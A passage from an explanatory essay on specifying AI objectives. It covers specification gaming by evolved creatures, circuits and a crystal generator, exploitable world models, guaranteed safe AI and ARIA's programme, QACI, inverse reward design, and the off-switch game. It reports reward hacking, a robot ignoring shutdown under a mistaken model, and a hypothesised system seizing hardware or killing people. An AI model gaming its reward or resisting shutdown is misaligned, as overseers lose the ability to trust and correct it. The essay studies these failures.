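| The amount of consciousness | Prefer ten billion people in agony to nine billion happy ones |

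Tegmark infers that a superintelligent system with any such goal could probably achieve more of it by eliminating humanity, because people are a historical accident and do not appear to be the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. This is a strong plausibility argument, though not a proof, against maximising a single quantity without limit. Tegmark's remarks about ordinary tasks suggest that it is weaker against a limited goal, such as cleaning one room by five o'clock.

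He may also be too optimistic in writing that goals stated in terms of physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined as the system becomes more intelligent. The goal in de Blanc's example of an ontological crisis was a temperature, which is a physical quantity.

Entropy in physics also depends on how people choose to describe a system. Suppose each of four grains of dust can be on the left or right half of a floor. The description "two on each side" fits 6 of the 16 possible arrangements, while "all on the left" fits only one, so the first has higher entropy. A description that specifies which side each grain is on fits exactly one arrangement, so its entropy is always zero. Designers who want to maximise physical entropy have to choose a level of description first.

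### Limits instead of goals

Physical laws are more useful to designers as limits than as sources of objectives. A robot with a 10-watt-hour battery can draw at most 36,000 joules from it on a single charge. No policy can exceed this limit, regardless of how the robot was trained or what its objective is.

This works because the hardware, not the objective, sets the limit. If designers instead gave the robot a large battery and penalised it for using more than 36,000 joules, the penalty would depend on a meter, and the robot might learn to make the meter read too low.

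Conserved quantities can also help check a measurement. Dust that leaves the floor has to go somewhere. If the camera shows a clean floor but the bin is no heavier, the dust may be on the table or under the rug, or the camera may be covered. A robot could defeat this check by putting gravel in the bin, but it would have to fool both the camera and the scales.

Physical limits don't separate harmful actions from useful ones. Pushing a vase off a shelf might take one joule, and cleaning the shelf takes more. Striking a match also takes very little energy, but it can start a fire that gets its energy from the curtains, so limiting a robot's battery does not limit the damage the robot can cause.

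Engineers can rule out every perpetual motion machine without examining the designs, because they would all violate the same few physical laws. Harmful acts such as breaking a vase, telling a lie or locking someone out of their house violate no physical law, so designers who want to prevent them have to describe the harm in other terms.

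## Can a model of the physical world guarantee that the goal is met?

Physical laws contain no term for harm, but they let designers predict what an action will cause. Designers could describe a harm in physical terms, such as "the vase is broken", and use a model of the physical world to predict whether a plan would cause it. The robot would then carry out only plans that pass this check. The check can be no better than the model. People have been running optimisers against models of physics since at least the 1990s.

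### Creatures that broke their simulators

An *evolutionary algorithm* makes random changes to a set of designs, keeps the ones with the highest scores, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories about such algorithms, selected from 90 that researchers sent in.

In one of these, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks to swim in simulated water. His simulator used the Euler method, which moves time forward in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors built up when parts moved fast. Some creatures gained energy from these errors by twitching small parts of their bodies very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

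A simulated spring shows where the energy comes from. If the spring vibrates at ω radians per second and each step lasts Δt seconds, the Euler method multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, whereas a real spring would gain no energy. When ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps. If the spring vibrates ten times as fast, the energy grows by about 170%.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues had similar trouble when they evolved soft robots in simulation. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the robots used these pushes to vibrate across the ground.

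Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier, and he got near-perfect scores almost immediately. The software was applying a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. In another project, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an algorithm used it to search for low-energy arrangements. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the algorithm found a solution that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

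Feldt's objective was sensible, since a pilot wants a landing with low forces. The error was in the simulator that calculated those forces, so this was a measurement gap. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection, so it can't show how often this happens. It does show that a model accurate enough for ordinary use can still fail under optimisation, because the search moves towards conditions where the model is wrong. Repairing the simulator often worked, and Sims's creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

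### A radio instead of an oscillator

Designers can avoid simulator errors by testing everything in the real world. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes an algorithm that evolved physical circuits. A computer set the switches that connected ten transistors, measured the output and calculated a score. The goal was a circuit that oscillated 25,000 times a second without using capacitors.

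For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and k is a constant. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. Layzell included the first term because transistors hardly ever start to oscillate by chance. Without some reward for a strong signal, even if it was only noise, evolution could not get started.

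Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

These circuits exploited an incomplete objective, because the formula described the output signal but did not require the circuit to generate it. The short sampling period made this gap easier to exploit by hiding how unstable the signals were. The circuits were physical rather than simulated, so they could not exploit an error in a model of physics.

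Even the successful oscillators depended on things that nobody had intended. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The circuits also failed to oscillate in simulations that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. A physical test therefore showed how a circuit behaved only under the conditions of that test. A model could be applied to other conditions, but it included only the physics that the modelers had thought of.

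### Penalising a network for breaking an equation

Engineers also put physical laws directly into the objective. They train a *physics-informed neural network* to represent the solution of a differential equation, such as the temperature at each point along a metal bar, and penalise it wherever it violates the equation. *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this penalty pushes the network towards a physically valid solution but does not guarantee one.

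Consider the equation u′ = u, which describes something that grows at a rate equal to its present size. The designers choose some test points, called *collocation points*, and calculate

loss = average of (u′(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ))² over the points xᵢ.

The function u = 0 has a loss of zero, because its value and growth rate are both zero, which satisfies the equation. Any multiple of eˣ also has zero loss. The equation determines how the quantity changes but not which of these solutions the designers want. If the quantity starts at 1, they have to specify that separately, for example by adding (u(0) − 1)² to the loss.

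The full loss still has a loophole if the designers test only a few points. Suppose they use the ten points 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1:

| Function | Equation error at the ten points | Error at the start | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eˣ, the right answer | 0 | 0 | 2.72 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Starts at 1, drops smoothly to 0 before x = 0.1 and stays there | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third function has a perfect score but is wrong almost everywhere. It badly violates the equation during the drop, where there is no test point.

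Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found this pattern in real networks. They plotted the error at and between the collocation points and saw that training had reduced it only at the points. When they added regularisation, which discourages overcomplicated functions, the failures disappeared on four standard test equations.

Others have explained such failures differently. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that the networks could represent the right solution but that the physics penalty made the loss very hard to minimise. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) attributes the failures to training that stops too early. According to *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022), the right values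 have to spread inwards from the starting points, and a trivial solution such as zero may take hold in the interior before they arrive. Different causes could operate in different cases. If Andersen and Matsubara are right, the problem is the same as with a small set of software tests, where the rule is correct but is checked in too few places.

### New crystals that were not new compounds

In a recent case from materials science, a model of the physical world was exploited and the objective was also incomplete. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose new crystals. A separate machine-learned program estimated each crystal's energy. The reward compared this estimate with the *convex hull*, the lowest energy that known materials made from the same elements can achieve. A crystal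 far above the hull would tend to break down into those materials.

In an early version of the reward, the reward kept rising as a crystal's computed energy fell further below the hull. The generator then produced combinations of elements for which the energy program gave absurdly low values and few known materials existed for comparison. Those values were errors in the physical model, like the overflow in Feldt's simulator.

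Another exploit did not depend on such an error. The generator arranged the atoms of a single element, such as magnesium, in a new way. The resulting crystal had an energy close to the hull and matched no crystal in the reference collection. The field's standard benchmark therefore counted it as stable enough, unique and novel, although chemists looking for new compounds have no use for it.

Before this training, 13.4% of the generator's proposals passed the benchmark. Training without a rule against single elements raised the pass rate to 37.6%, but 53.5% of the passing proposals were repacked elements. Excluding those lowers the rate to about 17.5%, so most of the apparent improvement came from repacking.

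The researchers then gave single-element crystals the lowest reward and ignored crystals with too few known materials for comparison. They also penalised energies too far below the hull, which they treated as failures of the energy program. With these rules, 45.5% of proposals passed, and only four of the 1,138 successes were single elements. A slower and more fundamental calculation matched the energy program's results on 63 of the 67 structures they checked. The improvement is large and appears real, although 23.5% of the successes still depended on comparisons with few known materials.

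Prakash and colleagues added each rule only after the generator had exploited the previous version. They could do this because a bad crystal on a computer harms nobody. Optimizing a physics-based score doesn't always produce obvious nonsense. *PMO-Dock* (2026) tests programs that design molecules to fit a protein, using a simulated measure of the fit. The researchers inspected the results and found no chemically implausible molecules, but inspection can't show whether a molecule would really bind to the protein.

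### Why imperfect models are exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, proves that high accuracy does not guarantee that a simulator is safe to optimise, unless the simulator is perfect. Better simulators should still leave fewer errors for an optimiser to find.

The paper's definition closely follows the one for hackable rewards. Keep the reward fixed, and let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the real world and Ĵ(π) the return that the world model predicts. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

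J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

An agent that trusts the model would then switch from π to π′ and do worse in reality.

The earlier example of three actions and a coin flip applies here too. Suppose a parcel's chances of delivery by three routes are really 100%, 80% and 0%, but the model gives them as 100%, 20% and 0%. The model ranks the routes correctly, but it rates a coin flip between the first and third routes, which has a 50% chance of delivery, above the second route, which is really much better.

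Like the theorem for rewards, this one applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or unless all policies have equal returns in the model or in reality. As with rewards, restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help.

Skalse and colleagues' proof for rewards relies on the fact that doubling a reward doubles the return. Returns don't scale this simply with changes to a world model, because a small change to what happens after one action also affects every later step. The new proof is instead based on how the predicted and real returns change when the policy changes slightly. The model is exploitable if some small change raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. If no such change exists for any policy, the two returns always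 rise and fall together, and the paper shows that they must then rank all policies in the same order.

Designers can find a safe proxy reward when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. The proof that one exists gradually turns the true reward into its negative. That method doesn't work for a world model, which has no negative because its probabilities can't fall below zero and must add up to one. The paper also gives a counterexample in which the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe imperfect model, so the problem isn't just a limitation of the method. Some finite lists may still be safe, but the paper leaves open whether any simple conditions would identify them.

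Like the theorem about rewards, this one counts even a tiny reversal as exploitation. The paper therefore adds a more practical result. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step, and designers can tolerate a reversal as long as it is worth no more than ε in reality or in the model. Let δ be the model's largest error about what happens next, over all states and actions. Then no reversal will exceed the tolerance if the agent's effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

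H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the designers can tolerate a loss worth one step's full reward, so that ε = 1, the formula gives:

| Largest error in the model's probabilities | Safe planning horizon |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11 steps |
| 0.01% | 101 steps |
| 0.0001% | 1,001 steps |

To plan ten times as far, the designers need a model about 100 times as accurate. A robot that makes one decision a second would need a model accurate to one part in a million to plan about 17 minutes ahead. Many models will do better than this, because the formula covers the worst case. However, δ is the error in the worst state, not the average error, and the designers may never have tested that state. Yu (2026) likewise concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe.

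### What a guarantee would cover

Guaranteed safe AI relies on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, includes more outcomes than can really occur, as a precaution. The designers may use a set of models or a probability distribution over them, and may leave out details that don't matter for safety.

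Suppose the robot can slide up to two cells on a wet floor, but the designers' model allows up to three. If the verifier proves that the robot never falls down the stairs in this model, it won't fall in reality either, even though the model is wrong about the floor. The theorem about exploitable models doesn't rule this out, because it concerns models that have to rank policies correctly. A cautious model like this one only has to include whatever really happens.

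But a model can be too conservative. If it allows slides of any length, no route is provably safe and the robot can never leave its charger. As with a shield, the robot would be safe but useless, so the designers would have to specify and prove separately that the room gets cleaned.

The verifier doesn't have to examine every possible run. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes *certificates*, compact mathematical objects whose existence implies that the system has some property. For example, suppose the robot must always be able to return to its charger, and the designers can show that each step of its return program brings it at least one centimetre closer. A robot ten metres away must then arrive within 1,000 steps. Finding a suitable measure of progress, such as the distance to the charger, can be very hard for a complicated system, but checking one is much easier. An untrusted AI system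 can therefore search for the measure while a small, trusted program checks it.

### Does the real world fit the model?

The certificate shows that the robot gets closer to its goal at every step in the model. If a real wheel slips, the proof is still valid for the model but no longer applies to the robot. Bird and Layzell's circuits show how hard it is to list everything that might matter. An engineer proving something about those ten transistors would probably not have included a computer across the room or the soldering iron on the next bench in the model.

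The starting conditions can matter just as much. The oscillator that depended on the soldering iron would start again without it when the computer set up the circuit afresh, provided the switches changed in the original order. The researchers suspected that this order left some electric charge behind. If so, even a perfect model of the circuit would not have predicted its behaviour without a measurement of that charge.

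Optimisation makes such omissions more dangerous. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one in 1,000 unsafe plans. This may be good enough for checking a single plan from an honest engineer. But if a planner submits 5,000 different unsafe plans, and the errors are independent, the verifier has an over 99% chance of accepting at least one. A planner that learns from its rejections may need far fewer attempts.

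One response is to bound the probability of harm instead of claiming certainty. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Such a limit is more honest than a claim of certainty, but it has to include doubt about the model itself:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

If the verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the total is just over 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would make almost no difference, because most of the risk is in the second term, which a proof within the model can't reduce.

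Better evidence about the model can reduce it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models suitable for formal analysis, and points to recent work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. Designers can also compare the robot's observations with the model while the robot is running, and switch to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. Ammann's plans include both the monitor and the backup. This would help if a wheel slips and the robot still has time to stop, but it would help less if the harm itself is the first visible departure from the model.

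Another response is to apply proofs only where the world fits the model closely. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme that built systems with formally verified components, including seL4, the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, among them a helicopter with people on board.

Software suits this approach because engineers have built computers to behave like their mathematical description. Bird and Layzell explain that an ordinary logic chip is also made of analogue transistors, but its designers arrange them so that each output quickly goes fully high or fully low. Small disturbances then make no difference, so an engineer can safely treat the chip as handling only ones and zeros. Bird and Layzell's own evolved circuits lacked these restrictions, which is how they came to use stray radio signals.

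Designers can do something similar outside computers by changing the environment to suit the proof. A robot on rails behind a fence is much easier to model than one that moves freely around a house. This makes guarantees practical for some physical systems, but limits what those systems can do and where. It helps little with a general-purpose assistant that talks to people and acts on the internet, because its designers can't control everything it might affect.

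Even a perfect physical model would also leave the specification gap open. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that satisfied all the formal requirements and performed twice as well as the best previous designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A correct proof based on a perfect model of light would have confirmed that the design met those requirements. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to examine carefully.

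### Britain's attempt to build it

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has put £59 million into trying to make guaranteed safe AI practical. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the country were to develop quantitative guarantees for particular applications.

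In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools, and it later moved the £18 million into developing the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without the programme's help. He also argues that feedback from a trusted proof kernel is much harder for a model to hack than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The kernel bugs of 2026 qualify that claim but don't refute it.

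ARIA has also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. Nora Ammann, the new director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. ARIA still hopes to return to physical systems such as power grids and medical devices as the programme's tools improve.

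ARIA made these changes because AI progressed quickly and the politics looked unfavourable, so they are not evidence that the mathematics failed. But the programme's most ambitious claim, that a world model could support guarantees for powerful AI acting in the physical world, will now get less testing than planned.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals also invited teams to attack the verified components, which could expose assumptions the proofs left out.

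ARIA's most prominently featured physical application is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes, and identified promising uses for AI. It is still working with companies to build and test the resulting systems. The project has laid useful groundwork, but it has not yet shown that a guarantee holds for an AI system in operation. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

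## Can the objective be defined as whatever people want?

Designers who can't list everything people care about could write an objective that refers to people's wishes without spelling them out, just as someone can refer to "the contents of that sealed box" without knowing what is inside. Some researchers have tried to define those wishes mathematically, as the answer a particular person would give under particular conditions. Others have tried leaving the AI system uncertain about its objective and having it learn from what people do.

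### A goal made entirely of mathematics

In *Orthogonal*, Tamsin Leake announced a European non-profit of the same name to pursue the mathematical version, known as *formal-goal alignment*. The designers would write a purely mathematical goal and then build an AI system that pursues it. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 survey of the field, quotes Leake's reason for leaving out human concepts. An AI system would have to interpret them using its own model of the world, which could lead to an ontological crisis when that model changes.

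A purely mathematical goal is also meant to prevent tampering. Leake's system would receive a fixed mathematical expression that takes no input from the world. The expression's true value, like the trillionth digit of π, is settled before the system starts, so nobody can change it by covering a camera lens or rewriting a program. On this view, the formal goal is the target itself rather than a proxy for it.

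That would remove the measurement gap for any system that really pursued the expression. But the expression also has to identify what people want, which Leake's main proposal, QACI, is meant to ensure.

### How QACI works

The name stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake explains the idea in a dialogue, and Leake and Persson set out the mathematics. It has five steps:

1. *Store a question.* Before anyone launches the AI system, a person's computer generates a very large random file, perhaps several gigabytes long. The file marks the place where a question could have been.
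2. *Be ready to answer.* The person reads the file straight away. If it contains only noise, there is nothing to answer. If it contained a question, the person would work on it for about a week and save a second file with the answer.
3. *Replace the question.* The mathematical expression describes the world as it would have been if the file had contained a particular question instead of noise.
4. *Find the answer.* The expression looks forward from that moment to the answer file that the person would have saved.
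5. *Score the actions.* The first question asks for a good way to score actions. The answer is itself a piece of mathematics that gives each possible action a score, and the AI system looks for the action with the highest score.

In the real world, the file contains noise and the person never answers anything, so the answer exists only as a mathematical fact about what they would have written.

One week is not long to decide what a powerful AI system should do, so the person may reply with a further question, which goes to the same person in another imagined week. By passing notes this way, they could reflect for as long as they liked. They could also ask for the results of calculations too long for any real computer, which the expression would treat as finished.

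The person can arrange the weeks in a large network, so that if a truck hits them in one week, the work can continue in the others. This protects well against accidents. If one week in 100 goes wrong and the failures are independent, three parallel weeks will all fail only one time in a million. The network doesn't help if the person has a mistaken idea of what is good, because they take the same idea into every week.

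If an AI system could ask a person its own questions, it might manipulate them into giving whichever answer was easiest to satisfy. QACI prevents this by fixing the first question in advance and placing the whole week before the system's launch. Leake's simplest version outputs one action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then halts. Leake expects this command to build and launch a better AI system.

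### Finding a file in the universe

The expression can't refer to "the file on the laptop in the office", because mathematics has no term for a laptop. Leake and Persson therefore define a search through every universe that a computer program could generate. The search looks for pairs of small programs. The first program in each pair separates a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second puts the two parts back together and can substitute a different file. Replacing the noise with a question produces the counterfactual world.

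A program could cheat by containing its own copy of the file, which would let it "find" the file anywhere. The search discourages this by giving more weight to simpler programs. In a typical scheme, each extra bit of program length halves the weight. A one-gigabyte file has 8 billion bits, so a program that contained it would have almost no weight compared with a short one that reads the file from a particular computer's memory. The file has to be long and random so that nothing else in the universe is likely to match it.

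The search also favours fast programs and counterfactual worlds that share most of their past with the real one. It takes the earliest match for the answer, because an AI system launched later might fill the future with forged answers. The answer file also carries a signature that is supposed to take too much computation for the AI system to produce.

The search may still find several candidates, so the final score of an action a is an average over the hypotheses h about which universe and which files are the right ones:

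score(a) = Σ P(h) · S_h(a),

where S_h is the scoring function found under hypothesis h. Suppose the right person gets 90% of the weight and a hostile forger gets 10%:

| Action | Person's score | Forger's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 |

The AI system chooses B, although the person prefers A. Leake hopes that random mismatches will cancel out but considers deliberate forgeries a harder problem. One suggestion is to replace the average with a bargaining rule that gives threats less power. Leake also leaves open whether a superintelligent system elsewhere in a quantum multiverse could forge any file, and how to protect the imagined week from someone who launches a dangerous AI system during it.

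### Other ways to point at a person

Paul Christiano described a similar construction in a 2012 blog post, *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity*. *Indirect normativity* means specifying a process for working out what is good instead of specifying what is good. Christiano proposed collecting detailed data about a person and using it to pick out a simple program that behaves as they do. The utility function is whatever this simulated person would write after a very long time in an imagined environment with unlimited computing power. QACI changes much less about the person's situation, since it replaces one file and everything afterward follows ordinary physics.

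Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) has the AI system find the person without using a file. As Leake summarises it, the system searches for an agent that had a large causal influence on the system's existence, checks that this agent is the intended user, works out the user's utility function and maximises it. The check matters because evolution also had such an influence.

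| Proposal | What the mathematics has to find | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's indirect normativity | A program that behaves like a given person | What the simulated person would write |
| PreDCA | The agent that brought the AI system into existence | Preferences inferred from that agent |
| QACI | A question file and an answer file | What the person would have written in the answer file |

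Leake chose files because we can calculate how unlikely a long random file is to occur twice, whereas nobody has an equally simple test for whether an agent is the right one. QACI also lets people state their own values, which PreDCA has to infer.

### Can anything pursue a goal that nobody can compute?

The most common objection to QACI is that no computer could simulate whole universes to find one person's answer. Leake replies that an AI system only has to make good guesses. What a friend is thinking about, for example, depends on the entire history of the universe, but people can still make a sensible guess. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 post defending such plans, argues that a very capable system will learn what people value as part of its model of the world, so the goal only has to point to those values. The system can then find a quicker way to work them out.

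This shows that an uncomputable goal can have a definite meaning, but it is less convincing as an account of how to train a system to pursue that goal. Designers who can't compute the true score can't use it as a reward or check the system's guesses against it. They would have to train the system on problems with known answers and hope it also did its best to estimate the true score, which brings back the learning gap. The 2024 post also accepts that if the expression points to the wrong thing, a capable system would understand its designers' mistake and maximise the wrong thing anyway.

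The person may be wrong too. In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether QACI would have worked with Mao Zedong or Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The post's writer was 60% confident that both men, and nearly everyone else, would reach almost the same values if they were rational enough. That is not much confidence for a plan that might hand one person's conclusions to a superintelligent system. The reader would not trust even their own conclusions, because great power may change what people want, and suggested pointing QACI at a carefully designed social process instead of an individual.

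Also, no known AI system takes a goal of this kind as input. Developers train today's language models on text and rewards, and a mathematical expression in the prompt is only more text. Leake assumes a system that does its best to solve a mathematical problem, but deliberately says little about how to build one because publishing the method could be dangerous.

Such a system would be dangerous because its goal gives no value to the world it runs in. Leake expects that the system would kill everyone if it could, to get more computing power for its problem, so the designers would have to isolate it from everything except its one output. The formal goal removes the system's reason to tamper with the objective but leaves it a reason to seize hardware. A reader of Leake's dialogue objected that a system under so many constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it worked,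 so designers could not start with a weak version and gradually make it more capable.

It is unclear whether anyone is still developing QACI. The 2023 survey estimated that roughly three people were working on it, with at least $438,000 in funding. Its successor, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, estimated one to ten people and listed one output and $55,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. The surveys may have counted funding differently, so the lower figure isn't clear evidence of a decline. The 2024 review listed QACI among the agendas with public outputs, not in its "graveyard" of inactive ones. An undated profile describes Leake as Orthogonal's head of research.

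### Treating the reward as evidence

The other approach gives the AI system no final objective at all. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. They have the robot treat this reward as evidence about what its designers want. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) · P(true reward).

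The middle term is the chance that designers with a given true reward would have written this reward for the training environment. It is high if the written reward leads to good behaviour there.

Suppose the designers give a cleaning robot 1 point for each item it throws away, and there were no documents on the floor in any training room. The robot considers two possible true rewards. Under one, throwing away a document is worth 1, like any other item. Under the other, it is worth −10. The written reward works equally well in training under both, so the robot has no reason to change its initial 50–50 estimate. When it finds a document, throwing it away has an expected value of

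0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5,

and it leaves the document alone. A robot that took the written reward literally would have thrown it away.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated landscapes where lava appeared only after training. Their robot avoided the lava because it planned for the worst case among the reward functions it treated as plausible.

The protection depends on how carefully the designers chose the reward. Suppose there had been documents in the training rooms. The robot might assume that designers who didn't care about documents would write this reward 90% of the time, and those who did care only 5% of the time. It would then be about 95% sure that documents don't matter, and throwing one away would have an expected value of about +0.4. If the designers had just forgotten the documents, the robot would treat their mistake as evidence of what they wanted.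 The protection also requires the true reward to be among the possibilities the robot considers.

### Assistance games and the off switch

An *assistance game* extends this idea from the written reward to everything a person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. A person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward by watching the person, who can help by choosing informative actions. For example, an owner might carry a cup to its usual shelf, even though a table is closer, to show the robot where cups belong.

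The 2023 survey describes training on human ratings as an industrialised form of reward learning. Developers usually turn the ratings into a single estimated reward and train the model to maximise it. This leaves out an important part of the assistance game, the model's uncertainty about its objective, which would make it cautious.

*The Off-Switch Game*, by the same group, shows what the uncertainty is for. A robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

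- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the action and lets the owner switch it off, an owner who never errs will allow the action only when it is good. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the owner in control of the off switch. Its reward needs no separate rule about off switches, because the owner's decision gives the robot new information about the reward it is already trying to maximise.

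Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is better than acting at once only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot believes the action is good with probability p, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring is better than acting when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

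| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an owner who never errs | Error rate above which the robot would rather act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. A driverless taxi should probably ignore a toddler who presses the stop button on a motorway. But the incentive to defer shrinks as the robot learns. At 99% confidence, deferring to even a perfect owner adds only 0.1, so a small loss from waiting for an answer would make the robot go ahead without one.

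### When the robot's model of people is wrong

Ryan Carey objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the off-switch result depends on the robot having a correct model. If programmers make a mistake in specifying the range of rewards the robot considers, the robot can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command.

For example, using the numbers above, suppose a programming error makes the robot 99% confident in an action that really has a 60% chance of being good, and the owner errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it ignores the owner. In reality, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. People most need an off switch when something has gone wrong with the robot, but the same fault can make the robot disregard it. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module,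 instead of the robot's whole model of what people might want. He also finds difficulties with simple ways of doing this.

More observation doesn't necessarily correct the model. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer what someone wants. They describe a person using a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R).

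Suppose an owner leaves dirty dishes in the sink every night. Several explanations predict exactly this behaviour:

| What the owner wants | How the owner acts on it |
|---|---|
| Dirty dishes in the sink | Perfectly rationally |
| Clean dishes | Forgets to wash them |
| Clean dishes | Always does the opposite of what would achieve the goal |
| Nothing in particular | Out of habit |

A robot that accepts the explanation in the top row will leave the dishes dirty, or even dirty more of them. Watching the owner for longer won't help, because for any reward, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Asking the owner doesn't settle the matter either, because an answer like "I forgot" is also behaviour, and to rely on it the robot has to assume that the owner is honest and knows the reason.

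When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for inferring what people want from their behaviour. Any pair of a planner and a reward that explains the behaviour can be used to calculate the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. But an absurd explanation, that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, is only a few lines longer than the policy. The true explanation, which includes all of a real person's biases, can therefore be at most slightly simpler than the absurd one, and it may well be more complicated.

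People can work out each other's wishes because they already assume a lot about how other people think. Designers can give an AI system similar assumptions, for example that people usually choose what they prefer but make random mistakes. The proof shows only that such assumptions can't come from the behavioural data. PreDCA has the same difficulty, since it has to decide which of its user's actions are mistakes.

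### What the designers assume instead

Each approach relieves the designers of some part of writing the objective, but the missing information has to come from somewhere:

| Approach | What the designers no longer have to write | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| QACI | What people want | The search finds the right files, and the person reasons well over many imagined weeks |
| Inverse reward design | A reward that is right in every situation | They chose the written reward carefully for the training environment |
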